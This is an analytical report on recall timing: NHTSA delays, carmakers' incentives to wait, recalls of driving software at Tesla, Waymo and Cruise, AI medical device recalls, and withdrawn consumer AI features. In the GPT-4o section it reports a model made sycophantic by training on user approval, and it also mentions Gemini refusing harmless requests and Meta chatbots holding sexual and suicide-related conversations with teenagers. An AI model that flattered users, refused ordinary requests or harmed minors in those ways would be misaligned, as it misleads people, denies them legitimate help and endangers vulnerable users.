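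These figures are much higher than those of Damavandi and Astvansh, who found that preliminary evaluations averaged 203 days and engineering analyses 539. Both sets of figures could be right, because Damavandi and Astvansh timed only closed investigations, which leaves out the slowest, and went back to 2009, when NHTSA worked faster. Eleven of the 27 cases in the audit were still open, so their final durations would be longer. But each of the audit's averages rests on only a few cases, because the 27 were spread over five types of investigation.

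The auditors also looked at eight investigations from 2021. Preliminary evaluations averaged 296 days, and the single engineering analysis took 307, which was within its target. These times suggest progress, but only weakly, because the auditors chose the cases by judgement rather than at random and half were still open.

NHTSA's staff blamed delays on limited resources, a surge in correspondence, slow internal approvals and manufacturers' requests for more time. The defects office grew from 54 employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021 but continued to open about 17 or 18 preliminary evaluations a year.

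NHTSA's handling of possible defects before it opened an investigation is more worrying than how long its investigations lasted. Of the 182 possible defects it had under review in September 2021, 74 lacked the score that staff were supposed to use to rank them. The auditors then followed ten of the highest-scoring defects. More than eight months later, five were still under review with no investigation open, and three of those five had a red rating. The ten had been waiting 771 days on average.

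Informal dealings with manufacturers sometimes failed too. In one case, NHTSA decided not to investigate because it understood from talks with the manufacturer that a remedy was coming. Four months later, the manufacturer could not remember the discussion and had done nothing.

In its reply, NHTSA said that missed deadlines and incomplete paperwork "do not demonstrate that NHTSA's safety interventions are insufficient". It argued that it begins pressing makers before it opens an investigation and may keep a case open after a recall to check that the remedy works. The agency accepted ten of the twelve recommendations in full and one in part. It rejected a recommendation to set a procedure for negotiating with makers, saying this could reduce its flexibility. It also said it had already revised its time targets.

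NHTSA is right that 617 days of investigation don't mean 617 days without a remedy, and Damavandi and Astvansh's data support this, since recall notices arrived early. The agency has also argued that regular talks with makers explain why recalls have risen while formal investigations have fallen. But its reply doesn't address the red-rated faults that were never investigated. For those faults, the agency's warning system worked, but the agency had no rule for how to respond to a warning. An AI company could easily end up in the same position if it sets up a severity score without deciding in advance what it will do when a score is high.

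### Why makers wait

NHTSA's delays only partly explain why recalls come late, since makers start most recalls themselves and generally have more information than the agency. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2015), who studied advertising before recalls, observe that companies often anticipate a recall months or years before they announce it. They may wait because delay is profitable, or because they don't yet understand what has gone wrong.

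#### Severe defects

Vehicle makers took longer to issue a recall when the defect was more severe, the opposite of what they should do if they put safety first. This finding comes from Eilert and colleagues (2017), as summarised by Damavandi and Astvansh. The study covered 381 NHTSA investigations from 1999 to 2012, all of which ended in a recall, and measured the time from the opening of the investigation to the maker's recall notice. The effect was weaker for brands with a reputation for reliability and for those with more past recalls. Investors reacted badly to longer delays, so waiting doesn't seem to have served shareholders either.

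Makers may well resist hardest when a recall would amount to admitting that their cars can kill. But the result has at least three other possible explanations:

- Severe defects may be harder to diagnose. An engine that cuts out once in 50,000 journeys can cause a fatal crash, but engineers may need months to reproduce the fault, whereas a rattling door panel is easy to find.
- NHTSA may start the clock earlier. Under its scoring system a severe fault needs fewer incidents to earn a red rating, so the maker of a dangerous car may have less evidence to work with on the day the investigation opens.
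- The easy cases may be missing. A maker that finds an obvious and deadly defect will often recall the car before NHTSA gets involved, which leaves the disputed ones in a sample made up of investigations.

Damavandi and Astvansh's review of other research gives some support to the first of these. Ni and Huang (2018) studied 1,251 car recalls from 2000 to 2012 and measured how long makers took to issue a recall after discovering the defect. Makers took longer if the fault lay in the design, came from a supplier's part or affected more models, all of which complicate the investigation. Makers that had carried out more recalls before took less time. Practice may make engineers quicker at diagnosis, though it may also make managers less afraid of the publicity.

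Makers also took longer when someone outside the company had reported the defect. This may be because outsiders' reports are vague and hard to confirm, or because companies are reluctant to accept bad news from outsiders.

The toy industry shows a similar pattern. Hora and colleagues (2011) examined 528 US toy recalls by 216 companies between 1993 and 2008. Design flaws took longer to reach a recall than manufacturing flaws, and companies further from the customer in the supply chain took longer than closer ones. Preventive recalls also came later than reactive ones, perhaps because an injury forces a company to decide. However, the study measured time from the toy's first sale, so its figures combine the time needed to discover a hazard with the time needed to act on it. A company that recalled a toy the day after finding a flaw would still look slow if the toy had been on sale for three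 years.

Severity seems to have the opposite effect on medical device makers. Mukherjee and Sinha (2018) studied recalls by 108 device makers and found that more severe injuries made companies less likely to under-react and more likely to over-react. So companies don't always respond slowly to severe defects. The slow response to severe car defects may be peculiar to carmakers, or to cases that NHTSA had to investigate.

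#### Waiting for somebody else to go first

A carmaker that has decided on a recall can still choose when to announce it. Mukherjee, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Hiding in the Herd*, analysed 3,117 car recalls over 48 years to see whether one maker's announcement prompts others. They used a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. They classed 73 per cent of the recalls as part of a cluster. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and included 7.6 recalls after the first.

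They then compared how share prices moved around each announcement. The first company to announce in a cluster lost up to 67 per cent more than those that followed. If a follower lost 0.6 per cent of its value, for example, the leader might lose 1 per cent. Followers benefited most when they announced soon after the leader, and the leader lost more after a longer period without announcements.

This gives each maker a reason to let a competitor go first. *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* (Roddel, 2021), the University of Notre Dame's account of the research, gives the example of a Ford recall for leaking fuel-tank valves in August 2017. Within days, Honda recalled fuel tanks and Chrysler recalled an oil hose. The researchers offer clustering as one possible reason for delays like those over Toyota's unintended acceleration and General Motors' ignition switches, which they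 link to 37 and 124 deaths, respectively.

Clustering alone doesn't prove that anybody waited. With 3,117 recalls in 48 years, there was one every 5.6 days on average, so even random timing would produce long runs without a 16-day gap. The Hawkes model is meant to separate this background rate from recalls prompted by earlier ones, but it can count recalls with a shared cause as if one had prompted another. For example, several makers may buy the same faulty part, or NHTSA may question a maker's rivals during an engineering analysis. One company's recall may also prompt others to check their own cars, which would bring their recalls forward rather than delay them.

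The difference in share prices is better evidence of a motive, though it still doesn't show that makers act on it. According to Roddel's article, they may do so "consciously or unconsciously". To prove delay, researchers would need to show that followers had known about their defects for longer than leaders had. They could test this with the dates that Astvansh, Ball and Josefy collected.

The motive to delay may also be weaker than the 67 per cent suggests. In *Recall Campaign Timing*, Kumar, Steven and Guntuka (2025) used NHTSA data from 2010 to 2015 and also found that recalling later than competitors helps a company, but that the benefit shrinks as the delay grows. The first company to recall had a sales advantage, and companies did worse when owners had to wait longer for a solution. Managers could reasonably choose different recall dates depending on whether they care more about this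 week's share price or next year's customers.

#### When it pays not to look

Mao, Dong and Lee (2022), in *Before It's Too Late*, work out what a maker would do if it cared only about profit. In their model, the maker chooses how hard to investigate a suspected defect and when to recall the product. Sales follow a Bass diffusion curve, a standard description of how a new product spreads. The product spreads slowly at first, then faster as buyers influence one another, then more slowly as the market fills up.

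In the model, a maker will consider delaying a recall when it notices the defect early in the product's life, expects publicity about the recall to hurt sales badly, and earns a high margin on each sale relative to the cost of the recall. Early on, most sales are still to come, so bad publicity puts more money at risk, and each lost sale costs more when margins are high. Unfortunately, an early recall would also protect the most people, because few of the eventual buyers have the product yet.

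A less obvious result is that a maker that would consider delaying a recall also puts less effort into finding out what is wrong, and even less when the defect is more likely to require a recall. The five-day rule may add to this temptation, since a company that never reaches a conclusion has nothing to report. Managers can delay a recall this way without anyone concealing anything, simply by assigning too few engineers to the investigation.

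Mao and colleagues report supporting evidence from the car industry. Their model describes what would benefit a company, but managers also worry about lawsuits, their reputations and the people in the cars. The model is most useful for identifying which products to watch most closely. A newly launched AI feature that is growing fast and earning well meets the first and third conditions, and probably the second if its maker has advertised it as safe. Being able to switch the feature off cheaply doesn't remove the incentive, because the cost that matters in the model is lost future sales.

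### Making the delay visible

*Hiding in the Herd* recommends that NHTSA require makers to report the date they first became aware of a defect, as the Food and Drug Administration already does for drugs and medical devices. According to Roddel's article, NHTSA has no such requirement. However, NHTSA's own guide says that a recall report must explain how and when the maker identified the defect, and Astvansh, Ball and Josefy extracted dates from these accounts.

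Both descriptions can be true, because the information is in paragraphs of text that are hard to sort or compare. A senior official in NHTSA's recall division told Astvansh, Ball and Josefy that the agency didn't have the information in a form it could analyse. Indiana University's *Study of auto recalls shows carmakers delay announcements* describes the proposal to put the date in a searchable public field.

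This would cost little and would expose a maker that knew about a defect but waited for a rival to act first. It would be less effective against a maker that avoids looking for defects, because weak investigation delays the awareness date and makes the company look prompt. A date the maker doesn't control, such as the date of the tenth similar complaint, would be harder to manipulate, but it would be unfair to some companies because similar complaints may have different causes. Publishing both dates would let outsiders see how long a maker took to recognise a problem and how long it took to act.

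## Recalls of AI software in cars and medical devices

Congress wrote American vehicle recall law with mechanical parts in mind, but NHTSA also applies it to driving software. A manufacturer that can send new software over the internet can repair a whole fleet in days, often without interrupting service. This makes a recall far cheaper than one for a faulty axle, and makes it easier to justify leaving the feature on while engineers work on a fix. But the manufacturer can confirm that every vehicle has the new software long before anyone knows whether it fixes the fault, a problem NHTSA has faced with both Tesla and Waymo.

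### Tesla's Autopilot

Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a set distance from the car ahead, while the driver is supposed to supervise it constantly. NHTSA began investigating it in 2021 and upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in June 2022 to find out whether the feature made drivers less attentive.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, covers 956 crashes reported through August 2023. Investigators set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The other 467 included 13 fatal crashes that killed 14 people. In 211 of the 467, the car hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least hit less hard.

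NHTSA concluded that Autopilot led drivers to trust it and did too little to check that they were watching the road. The software was working much as Tesla had designed it, and the danger came from how drivers could be expected to use it. This makes a remedy hard to verify, because engineers can test on a track whether a warning sounds, but not whether two million owners will heed it.

NHTSA raised its concerns with Tesla on 16 October 2023, and Tesla filed a recall on 12 December but kept Autopilot in service. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to the company, lists the five parts of the remedy. Tesla made the warnings on some models larger, monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and required more attention near traffic controls off the highway. It offered a new way of switching Autopilot on, meant to make it clearer when automatic steering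 had cut out. It also began withdrawing Autopilot for a week from individual drivers who had been inattentive too often.

On 25 April 2024, the day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened a "recall query", an inquiry into whether a recall remedy is adequate. By 6 May it had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software:

| Type of crash | Crashes in the original investigation | Crashes in cars with the remedy |
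|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit something in its path | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Car lost its grip, for example on a wet road | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Driver cancelled the automatic steering by accident | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The mix of crash types barely changed, but this doesn't show whether the remedy worked. A remedy that prevented half of every type would leave the mix unchanged, and if the remedy had worked well against only one type, 20 crashes would be too few to reliably show the fall in that type's share. To find out whether crashes had become rarer per mile, NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage with Autopilot on, separately for cars with and without the remedy.

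NHTSA had other reasons for doubt. Its test centre covered the driver-facing camera and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The new method of activating Autopilot was disabled by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could enable or disable it, even while driving. Tesla had also changed the closer monitoring of drivers since introducing it. NHTSA asked why Tesla had sent out separate updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turning lanes without making them part of the recall.

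As of December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the query, NHTSA doesn't appear to have published a conclusion, and owners have used Autopilot throughout. The 467 crashes don't prove that Tesla should have switched it off, because they are a count, not a rate. Determining whether a suspension would have saved lives would require comparing Autopilot with the same drivers steering for themselves on the same roads.

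A different Tesla case shows why regulators hesitate to suspend a feature on early complaints. In 2022 NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of 695,000 Teslas over complaints of unexpected slowing. It closed the case in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). If the agency had made Tesla disable the feature during the inquiry, drivers would have gone without it for years because of a fault that turned out to be minor.

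### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has more control over its cars than Tesla does because it owns the entire fleet. It can update or ground any vehicle without asking a customer, and in that respect it resembles a company that hosts its own AI model. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counts the June 2026 recall as the company's sixth, and Waymo announced two more in November.

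| Fault | Vehicles | First protective step | Service cut back? | Did it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses (December 2025) | 3,067 | New software, six weeks after the first known incident | No | Cars went on passing buses; cause under investigation |
| Entering flooded roads (April 2026) | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drove, the same day | Yes | Apparently, within a month |
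| Entering freeway construction zones (June 2026) | 3,871 | Freeway restrictions, after six incidents in nine days | Yes | In May, and again from October |
| Entering closed freeway lanes (November 2026) | 4,488 | Freeway ban, after 11 incidents in six weeks | Yes | No final remedy yet |
| Not staying stopped for police hand signals (November 2026) | 4,488 | New software, before the recall notice | Not reported | Too early to know |

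The months in the first column are those in which Waymo decided on or announced each recall. The restrictions often came earlier.

#### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its recall notice to NHTSA, Waymo explained why its cars had failed to do so. The software has a feature meant to keep the cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released a version that predicted other road users' behaviour in a new way. After that update, a car that had stopped for a school bus could treat itself as obstructing the bus and drive on.

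Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of one of its cars illegally passing a school bus on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report about another case. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, a safety committee approved a fix on 30 October, and every car had it by 17 November. The company didn't decide on a recall until 2 December, after comparing its cars with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. It reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

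Waymo filed its notice 79 days after the first incident, which was fast for the car industry. The average in Damavandi and Astvansh's contested cases was 579 days. But the recall itself took no car off the road and changed no software, because the repair was already complete.

According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Texas authorities had asked Waymo to go further and suspend service in school districts, but the company refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient. By then, Austin's school district had recorded 19 illegal passings, including one in which a student was still in the road. The Robot Report describes a letter in which the district said that five of the 19 happened after Waymo had assured it that new software would solve the problem.

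The district's evidence proved more reliable than Waymo's assurance. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency said most of the incidents happened after the fix was complete.

The later incidents don't necessarily mean that the original fault came back. Waymo repaired one cause, in which the software wrongly determined that a car was in the bus's way, but cars may pass buses for other reasons. NHTSA intends to establish what caused the later incidents. Illegal passings endanger children at the roadside whatever the cause, so a test of the remedy has to count all of them.

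Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Its later software may have solved the problem, but schools close for the summer, so the period covers fewer encounters with school buses than its length suggests. Citations also undercount incidents, since somebody has to see the car and report it, and the first case in Waymo's own chronology led to no citation.

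#### Floods and freeways

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into the water. Waymo restricted where and in what weather its cars could drive the same day, and decided on a recall four days later. When it filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) with NHTSA in May, it was still developing a permanent remedy.

The restrictions seem to have been too narrow. About two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas, which SFist (2026) attributes to extreme weather and to cars driving into flooded areas. The restrictions were still a sensible first step because they took effect within hours, didn't depend on a correct diagnosis, and left most of the service running. Waymo could also extend them when they proved insufficient.

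The freeway case is the clearest example of a feature that came back with its fault, or a very similar one. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, Waymo set out what had happened:

- On 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned of planned closures.
- On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.
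- On 16 June it began sending out new software, which recognised construction zones better and gave them more weight against other hazards. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records two restrictions and two returns within about ten weeks. The problems resumed in the autumn, after the second return. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The next day a Waymo drove briefly onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic on a freeway.

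California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from all the state's freeways on 11 November. It said the cars posed an "imminent hazard", the same phrase that American law uses for the emergency suspension of a drug. Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere else. The company had offered freeway trips in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems.

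Outsiders can't easily judge whether the June software helped at all. Waymo listed 13 incidents before it and 11 in the autumn, when the fleet was larger. If the cars were driving many more freeway miles by then, the incident rate may have fallen considerably. The new failures may also have had a different cause. But the DMV had to decide whether the cars were safe around road workers, and repeated entries into work zones after a repair were good evidence that they weren't.

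The raw counts can also mislead because every Waymo runs much the same software, so one badly marked closure can catch several cars in a row. The 13 spring incidents fell on only three days, so they are closer to three observations than to 13 as evidence of how often the software meets a situation it can't handle. This makes a suspension threshold harder to set. A sudden cluster may reflect a single unusual location, but a shared fault can also endanger the entire fleet at once, which rarely happens with human drivers.

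None of the 11 autumn incidents involved a collision or injury. Waymo also says its cars are involved in 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. If that figure is even roughly right, grounding the whole fleet could well have caused more injuries than it prevented, because many passengers would have travelled in cars driven by people instead. This argument is weak against the freeway ban, because an average over all driving is poor evidence of how safely the cars drive in construction zones, and Waymo could still drive on ordinary streets.

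### Cruise's lost permits

Three years earlier, the DMV had taken much more drastic action against Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and hadn't detected that she was underneath.

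On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test cars without a driver, but left in place its permit to test with a safety driver. The DMV's main stated reasons were that the cars were unsafe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The DMV said that Cruise met its officials the day after the crash and showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped. The officials learned of the dragging later, from another government agency.

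Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the whole recording to regulators, but that poor internet connections had probably kept some of them from seeing all of it. Cruise's employees knew about the dragging and didn't mention it, preferring to let regulators see it in the video. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators more than a plan to deceive them. Even if the firm was right, the DMV had no good reason to rely on what Cruise told it next.

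The DMV set no time limit on the suspension. It told Cruise how to apply for reinstatement and said it would not approve an application until the company had met the requirements to its satisfaction. It never published a measurable standard, such as a number of miles without a certain type of failure. This left the DMV free to respond to whatever it learned, but neither Cruise nor anyone else could tell how close the company was to returning.

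Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later. In November it recalled 950 cars to install software that would keep them still after a crash like the one in October. It estimated in the recall notice that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

The fault was too rare for road testing to confirm the repair. Cruise's driverless cars had covered only about five million miles in total, and over that distance a faulty car would probably have had the same clean record as a repaired one. Outsiders would have to trust simulations and engineering arguments from Cruise, which the DMV had just accused of withholding the most important fact about the crash.

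The company never regained its driverless permits in California. In 2024 it resumed supervised driving in a few cities, with a person behind the wheel. That September it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of crash reports, and in November it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report to the agency. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money it would take to compete.

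The comparison with Waymo is imperfect because Cruise's car had badly injured somebody, while Waymo's autumn incidents had injured nobody. The DMV therefore had reason to act more severely in 2023, regardless of what Cruise had disclosed. But Cruise had the new software ready within about five weeks of the crash and still didn't return, because it had lost the regulators' confidence and a software update couldn't restore it.

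### AI-enabled medical devices

Researchers can study recalls across AI medical devices as a class. The FDA lists the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, most of them software for reading scans, and publishes recalls separately. Lee and colleagues (2025) matched the list to the recalls in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, published in JAMA Health Forum.

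Of 950 AI medical devices authorised up to November 2024, 60 (about 6 per cent) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls, and delays or loss of function caused another 44. About 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation.

The last figure means that 43 per cent of recalls came within a year, not that makers recalled 43 per cent of devices in that time. It probably overstates the share of failures that come early in a device's lifetime, because the FDA authorised many of the devices recently and, as with the newest drugs in Rawson's table, only early recalls of those could appear in the data. Still, dozens of recalls within a year suggest that ordinary clinical use exposed faults that the makers' testing had missed.

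Lee and colleagues also found more recalls among devices whose makers had not reported clinical validation, which means testing the device on patients or their data. Most AI devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k), which requires the maker to show that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but often requires no new study in patients. The researchers suggest that this procedure lets weak devices through.

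That explanation is plausible, but the study can't establish it. Companies listed on a stock exchange made just over half the devices and accounted for more than 90 per cent of the recalls. They may rush products out to please investors, as the researchers suspect, or sell more units and so hear about more faults. Devices without published validation may also differ from the others in purpose or age. Some recalls may have had nothing to do with AI, because the FDA's list includes scanners and other machines in which AI is one of many components.

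Some of the six per cent of AI devices that were recalled may have stayed in use, because in a recall the maker may only send a software correction or tell hospitals to check certain results by hand. The study doesn't show how many of the corrections worked. The average of three recalls per device could mean that first repairs failed or that complicated machines have several unrelated faults.

The FDA can review plans for software updates in advance, whereas NHTSA can examine a fix only after the cars have it. Under guidance that the FDA completed in December 2024, the maker of an AI device can submit a plan for future updates along with the original product. The plan must describe the changes, how the maker will test them and what results they must achieve. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release updates that follow it without further authorisation. An unexpected fault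 may need a repair that no plan covers, but where a plan does apply, the maker can't switch to an easier test after something has gone wrong.

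## AI features withdrawn by their makers

An AI company that finds a fault in its product can usually switch the feature off without asking a regulator or explaining why. Four such withdrawals have enough public documentation to compare. In February 2024 Google stopped its chatbot Gemini from making pictures of people because some of the pictures were historically inaccurate. In January 2025 Apple switched off its AI summaries of news alerts on iPhones after they had garbled several headlines. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. In January 2026 Meta announced that teenagers would lose access to its AI characters, which are chatbots with distinct personalities.

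| | Gemini's images of people | Apple's news summaries | GPT-4o update | Meta's characters for teenagers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | Users' posts | A false headline under the BBC's name | Testers' unease before launch | Press reports in 2025 |
| Trigger | Wrong images spreading on social media | More false headlines and press criticism | Users' feedback and internal data | Unclear; a trial over harm to children was a week away |
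| First public warning to withdrawal | About a week | About five weeks | About three days to the first fix | At least five months |
| What users lost | Pictures of people only | Summaries for news and entertainment apps | The newest version | The characters, but not the AI assistant |
| What the maker changed | New image model, some subjects barred | User choice, labels and a warning | Checks before each release | New characters in development |
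| Return | After six months, in stages | After six months, in a test version | Earlier version took its place | None apparent by December 2026 |
| Evidence published on return | No test results | No accuracy figures | Not applicable | Not applicable |

### Doubts before the launch

The GPT-4o case is especially useful because OpenAI described what its staff knew before releasing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, which compares how small groups of users react to different versions. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they didn't explicitly identify flattery as the problem, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery. The company released the update because the users who had tried it seemed to like it.

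The favourable results were weaker evidence than they looked. Chatbots learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery. Its A/B tests also relied on those clicks and other signs of user preference. Because people often enjoy flattery, a more flattering model was likely to do better in these tests.

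OpenAI now says that releasing the update was the wrong decision, but this is easier to see in hindsight. The company had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it doesn't say how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. If testers have doubts about every update, those doubts are weak evidence of a problem. Still, OpenAI could have waited a few days while the testers worked out what was bothering them. Users already had a working version of GPT-4o, so the delay would have harmed them very little.

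OpenAI also had a written standard to test the model against. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave, has a section on avoiding sycophancy. A standard like this makes a withdrawal easier to justify, because the company only has to show that the model violates the standard, not that it has hurt anyone.

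After the rollback, OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's personality, honesty or reliability block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy and, in some cases, to offer an early trial to users who want to give feedback. It said it would announce even subtle updates in future. It hadn't announced the withdrawn update because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

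### From first warning to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded the model wasn't behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. Like Waymo's same-day limits on driving near floods, the new instructions gave people partial protection until a slower remedy was ready.

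Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people after about a week in which users found inaccurate pictures and shared them on social media, according to NBC Boston. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave the company's explanation. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people when someone asked for, say, a picture of football players, but had not allowed for requests where a range would be wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. The model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

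Apple suspended its AI-generated news alerts about five weeks after false summaries were reported. By 14 December 2024, Willison (2024) had noted two. One, under the BBC's name, said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of a US health insurer, had shot himself. The other turned a New York Times headline about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister into news of an arrest. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that the broadcaster complained in December but got no response until January, when Apple promised only to make the role of AI clearer. News organisations objected that this wasn't enough, and another false summary appeared, of a Washington Post story.

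Apple announced the suspension on 16 January. Developers testing an early version of its software got the change first, and other users had to wait for a later update, according to Straight Arrow News' *Apple pulling new AI news summary feature after series of false headlines*. Willison understood that the phone itself generated the summaries. An AI feature may be harder to withdraw quickly when it runs on customers' own devices, even if nobody has published the model's weights.

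Meta, which paused teenagers' access to its AI chatbot characters, took the longest to withdraw a feature. *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (Bell, 2026) describes earlier reports that some characters had held sexual conversations with teenagers. In August 2025, five months before the pause, Reuters also revealed an internal Meta document that permitted "sensual" conversations with underage users. The trade magazine Communicate adds that Meta's chatbots had given teenagers information about suicide, and that one had discussed a joint suicide. Meta first tried milder measures, restricting conversations on sensitive subjects and, in October, previewing controls that would let parents block the characters.

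Reuters' *Meta halts teens’ access to AI characters globally* (2026) reports that when Meta announced the pause in teenagers' access on 23 January 2026, it said they would lose access "in the coming weeks". Meta could have switched off its hosted chatbots much sooner, so either it didn't see this as an emergency or it needed time to work out which accounts belonged to teenagers. Meta was due to stand trial the following week over its apps' harms to children (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). The trial may explain the timing, though Meta had already been adding restrictions for months.

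In these four cases, the most dangerous fault got the slowest response. Eilert and colleagues found a similar pattern among carmakers, but four well-known cases aren't enough to establish one here. The response times may differ because some faults are easier to see. Anyone could ask Gemini for a picture and post the result, whereas a teenager's conversation with a chatbot is usually private. That helps explain why outsiders were slow to notice the problem, but it is a weaker excuse for Meta, which had written the rules its chatbots followed.

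### What came back

Google, Apple and Meta each said from the start that their suspension was temporary, before they could know whether a repair would work. None said what test result would allow the feature to return, or what would make them abandon it.

Google was also too optimistic about how long the repair would take. Four days after the pause, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he hoped to have the feature back within a few weeks. Axios' *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024) dates its return to 28 August, six months after the pause. A company deciding whether to suspend a feature has to estimate how long users will go without it. If repairs often take several times longer than expected, companies underestimate the drawbacks of suspending a feature.

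Google brought the feature back with restrictions. According to its *New in Gemini*, paying customers would be the first to get images of people, starting in English, through a new image model called Imagen 3. Gemini would not produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any depictions of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes. Free users began to get the feature in February 2025, according to a news summary by Tess Ryan. At first it worked on only some of the free accounts that Li checked for *Imagen 3 people generation starts appearing for free Gemini users*.

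Google had promised "extensive testing" before bringing the feature back. In August it mentioned better evaluation sets and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, but it gave no results. The omission was tolerable for this fault because any subscriber could repeat the requests that had gone wrong in February and look at the pictures. Outsiders can't check for rare or hidden faults as easily.

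The press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders said that Apple should keep its news summaries off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline. Jonathan Bright of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, told the BBC that companies cannot guarantee that a model will never make things up, except through human oversight. Taken literally, the group's condition would have required Apple either to keep the feature off permanently or to have a person check every summary.

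MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reports that Apple restored the summaries on 22 July 2025 in a test version of its iPhone software. Users could choose whether to turn them on for news and could report mistakes. Apple put the summaries in italics and labelled them as generated by its AI. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps* adds that anyone turning them on saw a warning in red that a summary might change a headline's meaning. Apple said it had improved the feature but published no error rate.

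The labels deal with only part of the original complaint. They make it clearer that false headlines don't come from the BBC itself, but readers who believe a labelled falsehood are just as misinformed. Like Tesla's warnings to Autopilot drivers, Apple's warning protects only those who heed it, and a summary that readers have to check against the original saves them little time. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* reported strange summaries soon after the return. A few examples can't show whether mistakes had become rarer, which is why Apple's error rates before and after the repair would have been useful.

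When Meta announced that it was pausing teenagers' access to its AI characters, it let them keep using its AI assistant. Meta said its new characters for teenagers would come with parental controls and stick to subjects such as education, sports and hobbies, but it does not appear to have released them as of December 2026. In October, the company began letting parents see which topics their children had raised with the assistant, but not the conversations themselves (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*).

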